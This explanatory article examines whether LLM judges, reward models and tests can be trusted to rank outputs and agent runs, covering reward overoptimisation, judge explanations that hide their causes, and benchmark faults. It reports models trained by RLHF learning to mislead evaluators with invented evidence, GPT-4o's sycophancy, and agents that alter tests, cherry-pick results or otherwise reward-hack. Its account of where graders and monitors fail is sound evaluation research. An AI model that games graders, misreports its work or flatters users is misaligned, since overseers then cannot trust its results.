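If a judge writes that Summary A is better because it mentions the age limit, the age limit may not have affected the verdict. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They showed six language-model judges pairs of texts and labeled each text with a detail that should not matter, such as that it was written in 2025 or in 1950. Then they swapped the labels without changing the texts.

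Suppose a judge picks the first text in 70 of 100 pairs when it carries the "new" label, and in 40 when it carries the "old" one. The shift is 30 percentage points. Marioriyad and colleagues also counted how often the judge's explanation mentioned the label. They used 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of stories, with these results among others:

| Judge | Texts | Labels | Shift in points | Explanations that mention the label |
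|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Answers | New or old | 30 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Stories | New or old | 71 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Stories | Human or language model | 45 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | Stories | Educated or uneducated author | 74 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Answers | New or old | 32 | 57% |
| Qwen3-235B | Answers | Black or white author | 3 | 46% |

The judges favoured texts with the labels "new", "human" and "educated", usually without mentioning them. Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had no consistent effect. The last row shows that Qwen often mentioned the author's ethnicity, although it barely affected the verdicts. So a judge's explanation is not reliable evidence of what influenced its verdict.

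*The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study by the same group, found that GPT-4o and Gemini favoured texts labelled as new. Some of these preferences may be defensible, since a scientific explanation from 1950 is more likely to be out of date, though this hardly applies to a story. But if the date was a good reason, it should have appeared in the judge's explanation.

The prompt probably made the explanations less faithful by asking for the verdict first and a brief reason second. A language model writes its output in order, so a reason written after the verdict can't have produced it. Asking for the reasons first may help, but it doesn't guarantee faithful explanations. Marioriyad and colleagues cite 2023 research in which models wrote out their reasoning before answering and still rationalised biased answers. All six judges are older models, so current ones may behave differently.

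People do the same thing. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by theorizing about what would plausibly influence someone, rather than by observing what influenced them. A human rater's written explanation is therefore not reliable evidence of what caused the rating either.

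An explanation that didn't cause a verdict can still be a good argument for it. If the judge writes that Summary B leaves out the age limit, the doctor can check that this is true and decide that it matters for her patient. She then has a reason to prefer A, whatever led the judge to its verdict. But she has learned nothing about how the judge will rank the next pair, and nobody checks the reasons for the hundreds of thousands of verdicts in a training run.

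A tester can check whether a stated reason matters to the judge by removing the detail it cites. If the judge's stated reason for preferring A is that A mentions the age limit, deleting the age limit from A should at least weaken that preference.

Rubric graders need a similar test. When a program adds up a grader's marks, the marks determine the total, but the grader's overall impression may have determined the marks. This probably happened when English teachers rated essays for creativity in Ellis Page's study. A tester could delete the age limit from 50 trial summaries and compare all the marks before and after. Only the mark for describing who was left out of the trial should fall. If the clarity mark also falls in 20 of the summaries, the marks are not separate reasons.

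### Judges that reason before they grade

Newer judges write out a long chain of reasoning before grading. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared such judges with ones that grade immediately. They treated a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller judges to reproduce its grades from 0 to 9. The judges that reasoned also learned to imitate its reasoning. They then used each judge to train policies and had the gold-standard model grade the policies' outputs.

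Before training, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning had an agreement of 0.42 with the gold standard without a rubric and 0.61 with one. Training raised these figures to 0.88 and 0.90. A reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters reached 0.89, so by agreement alone it was about as good as the trained judge with a rubric.

Policies trained on rewards from the immediate judges, including the one with the rubric, eventually got nearly perfect grades from those judges but poor grades from the gold standard. Policies trained on rewards from the reasoning judges got good grades from both those judges and the gold standard.

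Writing out reasons did not by itself produce this difference. Liu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to reason without showing it the gold standard's reasoning. Its agreement was 0.860, compared with 0.859 for a 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned from that reasoning. But policies trained with the larger judge did badly by the gold standard, while those trained with the smaller one did well. The content of the reasoning evidently affected training in a way that agreement on ordinary answers didn't show.

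But answers could score well by the gold standard without being good. When Liu and colleagues read outputs from one of the successful policies, they found it had learned to mislead the judges instead of helping the user. The gold-standard model, whose reasoning the smaller judge had learned to imitate, kept giving these outputs high grades even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against such outputs.

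## Does the ranking hold when it is used to select and train?

Most tests of a grader use outputs that were not chosen for their scores. When the grader is used to select outputs, its scores decide which ones are kept, and an output can rank first because it is good or because the grader overrates it. A grader that is right on average can therefore be wrong about most of the outputs it selects.

### Why the winner is overrated

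Suppose a hospital's policy writes summaries whose true quality for the doctor is normally distributed, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The grader's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. The grader then ranks two random summaries correctly 75% of the time.

Now the hospital generates several summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. A summary needs a high total to win, and on average its quality and its error supply equal shares of that total:

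| Candidates | Winner's average score | Winner's true quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for errors of this kind:

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × quality variance ÷ (quality variance + error variance)

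When true quality and scoring error have equal variances, half of the winner's score is error on average. Adding candidates increases both the overestimate and the winner's expected true quality. If the hospital takes the score literally, it will get a worse output than it expects, but adding candidates won't lower the expected quality of the output it selects.

Quality falls only if the errors are larger among the highest-scoring outputs. Suppose one summary in 100 gives the reduction in migraine days as 11 instead of 1.1, the grader scores it above every correct summary, and its true quality is −3. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such a summary, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the problem. But the chance that at least one appears is 4% among four candidates, 15% among 16 and 63% among 100. The average quality of the top-scoring summary would be 0.58 with four candidates,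 0.62 with 16 and −1.25 with 100.

### Measuring how hard a developer selects

To compare best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning, researchers measure how far each one moves the outputs from those of the original policy, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. They divide each output's probability under the new system by its probability under the original policy, take the natural logarithm, and average the results over the new system's outputs. The divergence is zero if the probabilities have not changed.

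For best-of-n the answer has a simple formula. Take an output that scores higher than a fraction u of the policy's outputs. It beats n − 1 random rivals with probability u^(n−1), and it could be any of the n candidates, so selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n−1). The logarithm of that factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. Among winners, log u averages −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

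as long as no two outputs tie. For 16 candidates this is 2.773 − 0.9375, or 1.84. For 1,000 it is 5.91, so a developer needs about 60 times as many candidates to go roughly three times as far.

### A gold model in place of people

Tracking true quality during optimisation would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. Finally, they optimised a policy for each proxy's score and scored the results with the gold model.

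The proxy scores kept rising. The gold scores rose at first and later fell. If d stands for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold model's scores:

best-of-n: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A higher α means faster improvement at the start, and a higher β means an earlier and steeper decline. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, best-of-n gains 0.75 points at d = 1, which takes about six candidates. The gain peaks at 1 point at d = 2, with about 150 candidates, and falls back to 0.75 at d = 3, with about 22,000.

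Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it with up to 60,000. The curve still fitted, which is better evidence than a fit to results they already had. In both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

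In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so the same KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimization in both methods. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

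They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a proxy could learn to keep rewarding length even past the point where readers give up. As with the rare summary with the misplaced decimal point, ordinary pairs contain too few such cases to reveal the failure.

The gold model is also a reward model, with whatever errors it learned from OpenAI's contractors. The experiment therefore measures how far the proxies depart from the gold model, but not how far the gold model departs from what people need.

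Later researchers found the same pattern with other methods and standards. Developers can skip the separate reward model and train a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. The curve's error was half that of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse, so over-optimisation is not just a preference for long answers.

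Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had reward models choose among up to 32 solutions to programming problems, then checked the chosen solutions with test programs instead of a learned grader. With many of the reward models, the chosen solutions got worse once the number of candidates passed a certain point. This happened with at most 32 candidates, compared with thousands in the older experiment.

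### Choosing among answers to one prompt

Selection can also fail without any decline, because a grader that looks accurate may not help much in choosing between the available answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from anonymous models. Each prompt had four serious answers from large Llama models, each with a reference score for quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded every answer from 0 to 100, and the highest-graded answer to each prompt was selected, with ties broken at random.

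Across all answers, the judge's grades correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average to compare answers within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. A judge that gives 90 to every answer to an easy prompt and 50 to every answer to a hard one will show a good overall correlation, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same prompt. In this dataset, 81% of the variation in the reference scores was between prompts.

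Landesberg measures the benefit of selection as

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) ÷ (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks)

The judge recovered 21.0% of the gap between random picks and the best answers. For example, if random picks averaged 0.70 and the best answers averaged 0.90, the judge's picks would average 0.742. The judge chose the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

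Adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although the judge got no better at telling the original answers apart. A developer who tests a grader on a mix of good and terrible outputs may therefore expect far too much of it.

One problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different grades, so it gave both answers the same grade in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg asked it to compare two answers directly, recovery on a set of 7,000 pairs rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though 500 easy pairs inflated both figures. In a stricter test on 40 prompts, recovery was lower when the judge compared every pair among four answers (68.6%) than when it graded them singly (79.8%). Direct comparison evidently does not reliably improve recovery. Recovery also depends heavily on the set-up, since it reached 79.8% in this test but only 21.0% in the main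 one.

The reference scores are also imperfect, and their errors matter most when answers are close. The answer with the highest reference score got there partly by luck, so even a judge that measured true quality perfectly would recover less than 100%. These errors can't explain all of the shortfall, because other judges did much better with the same kind of reference scores. Among five judges on a shared set of 500 prompts, recovery ranged from 18.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2. All five had a lower correlation within prompts than overall.

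Some newer benchmarks avoid the problem by testing the choice directly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), for example, does this with groups of four responses. The paper reports that its scores correlate strongly with results in best-of-n selection but are a less dependable guide to training.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict a better trained model?

The most direct test of a grader for training is to train a policy with it and have people judge the result. Frick and colleagues did this with nine well-known reward models. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, the researchers paired its top-ranked answer to each prompt with a random lower-ranked one, then used the pairs to train a separate copy of Llama with DPO. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the nine trained models and three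 that had not been trained this way.

The table's figures are for hard prompts and come from *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues' summary of the same project. The middle columns show how often each reward model agreed with individual votes and how closely its ranking of 20 other language models matched the voters' ranking.

| Reward model | Agreement with votes | Rank correlation over 20 models | Trained model's score |
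|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The untrained Llama scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement. The top and bottom entries in the table are 44 points apart, which on the usual scale for such scores means the top entry would win about 56% of votes against the bottom one.

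In these nine rows, a reward model's agreement with votes correlates at 0.71 with the trained model's score, while its accuracy in ranking the 20 models correlates at −0.05. The Skywork Gemma model ranked the 20 models best but was the worst at choosing between individual answers, and the policy trained on its choices did not improve. This fits Landesberg's result, since a reward model can rank language models by how much people like them without reliably picking the better answer to a given question.

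Frick and colleagues report that their best measure had a correlation of 0.77 with the trained models' results. Scores on the older RewardBench correlated negatively with those results. The researchers had picked reward models with similarly high RewardBench scores, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that a high score is harmful.

With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many measures across many kinds of prompt, so the measure with the highest correlation likely owes some of its lead to luck, as the winner of a best-of-n selection does. The correlation would probably be lower with a new set of reward models. The result is still useful because it links an inexpensive test to people's opinions of the trained models, but it applies to one base model and one training method, DPO. Because DPO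 trains on a fixed set of answers, it may give a policy less opportunity to exploit a grader than reinforcement learning does.

### Accurate graders that teach slowly

Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If a grader gives three likely answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, the order may be perfect, but the policy gets almost no push towards the best one. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) analyse this using reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers the policy might write to the same prompt.

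They prove that when reward variance is low, the time needed to improve a policy by a given amount is at least proportional to

1 ÷ (reward variance)^(1/3)

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum ten times as long. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model in the proof scores one good answer far above the rest, which it ranks in the wrong order.

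In their main experiment, a larger reward model again stood in for the truth. Razin and colleagues trained five graders on different mixtures of answers and built a sixth that kept the true order but squeezed the scores together. They adjusted all the scores to a common scale, because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance without separating the answers any better. Three of the graders and the true reward compare as follows:

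| Grader | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on answers from an existing dataset | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on the dataset's answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| True order, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| True reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

Training on the grader whose scores were squeezed into a narrow range improved the policy much more slowly than training on less accurate graders. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one imperfect grader produced better results than training on the true reward. Reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true reward after one pass, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These figures come from only six graders, one of them deliberately designed to make training slow.

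The theorem concerns the speed of training, but accuracy still determines the outcome. With longer training, the gains from imperfect graders levelled off earlier and could reverse. In another experiment, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's scores the most, but the true reward did not rise accordingly because the model was inaccurate. Best-of-n selection ignores the gaps between scores, so a perfect ranking is always enough to pick the best output.

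Reward variance also depends on the policy, since a grader may separate one model's likely answers well but not another's. Razin and colleagues found that which of four public reward models worked best depended on the policy being trained. Malik and colleagues warn that results can be much worse when the reward model and the policy come from different families of language models. Developers therefore can't rely on a single ranking of reward models to choose one for training.

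### Training that misleads evaluators

So far, the people or programs checking the result have been independent of the optimisation. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on a proxy for human approval also makes human checks less reliable.

The researchers trained small language models with reinforcement learning on two tasks. One was to answer a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The other was to write a program. The researchers then paid evaluators to judge answers from before and after training, with higher pay for correct judgments. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 evaluators had ten minutes each.

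Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because their evaluators also relied on a few simple tests. Judged by agreement with the evaluators, this reward was a good grader, since its correlation with their judgments was 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between the evaluators themselves.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' errors before | Evaluators' errors after |
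|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model from general votes | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but the trained models became more convincing when they were wrong. After training with the reward model built for the task, evaluators accepted 65.1% of wrong answers, up from 41.0% before, and misjudged more than half of all answers. The models learned to back wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' tests but failed others.

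The models were small and are now old, and the evaluators would presumably have caught more errors with more time. But time limits are normal in paid labelling, and newer models can probably argue better. The study shows that the grader and the raters can keep agreeing during training because the policy learns to exploit mistakes they share.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

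The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", although each change had looked beneficial by itself. The ratings are informative because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer.

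None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The update generally did well on offline tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was a weak check because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on those ratings whether or not its answers serve people better. The expert testers' impressions were less precise but didn't come from the signal used in training. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

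On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce its sycophancy, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. OpenAI called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. It did not publish an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much that signal contributed.

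### Limits, retraining and combined graders

Developers can still select and train with learned scores. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose before it fell, so a developer who stops early enough keeps the improvement. The penalty for drifting from the original policy, which InstructGPT's developers also used, worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score reached at a given distance from that policy. Knowing when to stop is difficult because the proxy score keeps rising after the gold score peaks.

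Developers can also retrain the grader on the policy's new outputs. Gao and colleagues calculate what k rounds of retraining would add if the curve for reinforcement learning started afresh each time:

extra gain = β × d × log k

With α at 1 and β at 0.5, a single run to d = 4 would gain 1.2 points, while four runs of length 1 would gain 4. They did not test this projection, which assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Razin and colleagues' results support part of the idea. Their grader trained on the policy's own answers was 66.0% accurate on those answers, compared with 58.7% for the one trained on the existing dataset. They also found that graders with low accuracy on the policy's answers were poor for training and tended to be exploited, even if they did well on the dataset.

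Retraining the grader requires accurate new labels, however. If the labels come from evaluators as rushed as those in Wen and colleagues' study, the new grader may learn to approve the arguments that misled the evaluators. Giving evaluators more time or the full trial results would address this problem more directly than collecting more labels of the same kind.

Combining graders works well when their errors are independent. If the hospital averages four graders like the one at the start, the top-scoring summary of 16 has a true quality of 1.58 instead of 1.25, and the overestimate shrinks from 1.25 to 0.39. Real graders share many of their errors, so the gain is smaller. On hard prompts, the best combination of judges that Frick and colleagues tested agreed with 68.6% of votes, against 67.7% for the best single judge. If all four of the hospital's graders gave high scores to the summary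 that promised 11 fewer migraine days, averaging them would not help. The GPT-4o update also shows that adding a signal can make a combination worse, if it reduces the influence of another signal that was preventing a fault.

These methods can justify relying on a ranking within the range where someone has checked it. To find that range, the hospital could generate 64 summaries for each of 100 trials and have the grader pick a winner from the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. Doctors with the full trial results and enough time would then compare the winners without knowing which was which. Suppose they prefer the winner from 16 to the winner from 4 in 65 trials, but the winner from 64 to the winner from 16 in only 48. The hospital then has good evidence for choosing among 16 summaries instead of 4, but none for going up to 64. If it later trains the model that writes the summaries on the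 grader's scores, the summaries will change, and the doctors will have to compare them again.

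## Can graders rank what agents do?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by clicking through websites or running commands on a computer. Agents are in some ways easier to grade than summaries, because a program can often check the result and the software usually keeps a record of everything the agent did. But the record may contain hundreds of actions, and some of their effects appear in neither the record nor the result. How the agent reached its goal can also matter as much as whether it did.

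### Repairing the program or altering the test

Suppose a hospital has a program that calculates children's doses, and a test that checks the program's answer for one case against the correct dose, 150 milligrams. The program returns 15, so the test fails. The hospital asks each of two agents to make the test pass. The first finds a misplaced decimal point in the program and fixes it. The second changes the expected dose in the test from 150 to 15. The test passes in both cases, but the second agent has left the hospital with a program that calculates a tenth of the correct dose and a test that no longer detects the error.

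Outcome grading scores only the result. If the grader runs the test as each agent left it, the two agents tie. Step grading scores the actions along the way, as the process reward models mentioned earlier do for the lines of a mathematical solution, so it could mark down the edit to the test. A developer can also improve outcome grading by running a copy of the test that the agents could not change:

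| What the grader checks | Agent that repaired the program | Agent that altered the test |
|---|---|---|
| The test as the agent left it | Pass | Pass |
| An untouched copy of the test | Pass | Fail |
| The list of changed files | The program | The test |

The last row doesn't show which agent did better. If the right dose was 15, the test was wrong, and an agent that changed the program to return 150 would have created a tenfold overdose. A step grader that marked down every edit to a test would then score the dangerous run higher. The hospital's purpose was to get correct doses, and whether an edit served that purpose depends on facts about the drug.

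*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments that deliberately create such a conflict. Agents received programming problems in which one expected value in the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed a test. Their instructions were not to alter or bypass the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent could pass all the tests only by cheating, so a grader that accepts whatever passes ranks every successful cheat above the honest agents, which failed the test or reported the fault.

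Cheating of this kind, in which an agent satisfies the grader without doing the task as intended, is called reward hacking. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, points out that a model's intentions don't affect whether a measurement is valid. If an agent can pass in a way the evaluator didn't foresee, the test may not measure what people think it does. Comparisons between models also become unfair to those that keep closest to the intent of the instructions.

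### Comparing judges and rules with experts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) checked automatic graders against experts on 1,302 runs by web agents, with tasks that included shopping, posting on a forum and updating schedules in office software. Six experts looked at screenshots, actions and the agents' written reasoning. For each run, they recorded whether the agent had succeeded, whether it had taken unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it had repeated itself without making progress. When a second expert labelled some of the runs, the two agreed about success in 89.3% of them.

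Lù and colleagues tested 12 language-model judges, along with the original benchmarks' rules for checking results. Precision is the share of runs the grader accepted that the experts also counted as successes. Recall is the share of the experts' successes that the grader accepted.

| Grader | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% |
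| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge reached a precision of 70%. The rules were more precise but missed 44% of the successes. In one task, a user asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the exact text "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gives the same answer in a full sentence fails.

Which grader is better depends on what the developer wants it for. Suppose agents complete 1,000 runs and 300 of them succeed. At the rates in the table, the GPT-4o judge would accept 249 successes and 108 failures, while the rules would accept 168 successes and 32 failures. A developer who wants to train a policy to imitate successful runs might prefer the rules' smaller set because it has a lower share of failures. A developer who wants to know how often the agent succeeds would get too high a count from the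 judge (357) and too low a count from the rules (200).

A constant overestimate or underestimate would still leave the agents in the right order. These are the success rates on WebArena, one of the five benchmarks:

| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

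Lù and colleagues point out that the rules rank Qwen above GPT-4o, which reverses the experts' order. Their own judge does the same. The percentages fit 78 tasks for each agent, so the judge's reversal depends on two runs and the rules' on three. With so few tasks, neither grader's scores show that Qwen is better, but anyone choosing by either grader's published scores would have picked the agent that the experts thought worse.

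The judges often accepted the agent's account of what had happened. In one run, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. In another, an agent opened the wrong product page but said in its reasoning that it was the right one, and the judge agreed.

Side effects were even harder to judge. Lù and colleagues report detailed results for a judge based on GPT-4o mini, a small model. Experts found side effects in only 6.5% to 7.2% of the runs that it flagged for them, depending on what the judge saw of the final web page. An outcome check is most likely to miss agents that succeed while causing unnecessary damage, and this judge was of little use for finding them.

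All these judges date from early 2025 or before, and current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. The rules would still fail, because a rule that requires an exact phrase rejects good answers that are worded differently, however capable the agent is.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests only sample a program's behaviour, and the person who writes them decides what to sample, although a grader that runs tests seems safer than one that looks for a phrase. *SWE-bench Verified*, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 problems from real open-source projects. An agent reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and it succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests. Three engineers reviewed every problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

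OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests enforced details that a correct solution didn't need, such as, in one problem, a function name that the description never mentions. In another 26, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. One description covers a single fault, but the tests come from a change that repaired three. The remaining seven problems had other faults.

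The 59.4% comes from a group of problems selected for being hard to solve. Tests that reject correct work make a problem harder to solve, so the 362 problems outside the audit probably contain proportionally fewer faults. The 82 faulty problems are still 16.4% of the whole benchmark, which is enough to affect comparisons between the best models. An agent that solved every other problem and none of these 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%.

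Models can pass some faulty tests by remembering the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from the project's later release notes. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks. A model that had seen more of the answers in training could therefore outrank a model that is better at programming.

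OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, and reported that leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Tests can also pass work that should fail. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examines passes on five sets of agent tasks and separates clear violations from unearned passes that may not have involved cheating. Among models released before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, newer ones generally had higher violation rates. The comparison is limited because it counts only tasks that every model in a group had apparently passed, and because the agents' access to the internet and the code's history varied.

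The same faults affect training, where a grader's mistakes change the policy. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training agents with reinforcement learning, says the developers audited their tasks before training but still had to make 305 fixes across 114 collections of code during the run. Some public collections leaked the answers to the agents. Another lacked programs that 982 of its tasks needed.

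### One bad step in hundreds

A grader that reads an agent's whole record should notice things that a test of the result misses, but these records are long. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) presents HackBench, a collection of 169 records of research agents that cheated at some point. The median record has more than a million characters and 264 commands, of which one is a cheat. Researchers inserted the cheats in 128 of the records, so these cheats may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones.

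Suppose a grader checks each command separately, always recognises a cheat and wrongly flags 1% of honest commands. In a record with 264 commands and one cheat, it will flag the cheat and, on average, 2.6 honest commands. Nearly three quarters of its flags are therefore mistakes, even though it judges 99% of the commands correctly.

Averaging the step scores can also hide a serious fault. If the cheat earns 0 and the other 263 steps earn 1, the cheating run averages 0.996. An honest run of the same length with two useless steps scored 0 would average 0.992 and rank lower. As with the rubric for the bicarbonate dose, a serious fault needs to cap the score or disqualify the run.

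An agent can report a misleading score even when no single step is wrong. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) studies agents that try to improve a model's score on a benchmark. The GPT models rarely cheated, but in three of the four cases where they did, the agent repeated the same procedure with different random starting values and reported the best result. Each repetition is ordinary research practice, but choosing the best result inflates the score, just as best-of-n selection inflates the winner's score. Nothing in the final run would reveal this, but someone with the full record could count the attempts.

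An agent's written reasoning can also help a grader find cheating. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues report in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor that reads the reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only actions and outputs. But the reasoning is better evidence of what the agent is trying to do than of what it has achieved. An agent that plans to cheat may write down the plan, while one that misreads a page writes down its mistake, which is how judges could believe an agent's account of the wrong product page.

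### How often agents cheat

On 1 December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a measure of reward hacking. The measure, which covers 20 models, is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Each scenario is an ordinary task that an agent can complete honestly or by a forbidden shortcut, such as tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its point, or crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

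Gray Swan's page gives the rate for Gemini 4 Neon, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists the others in this table:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

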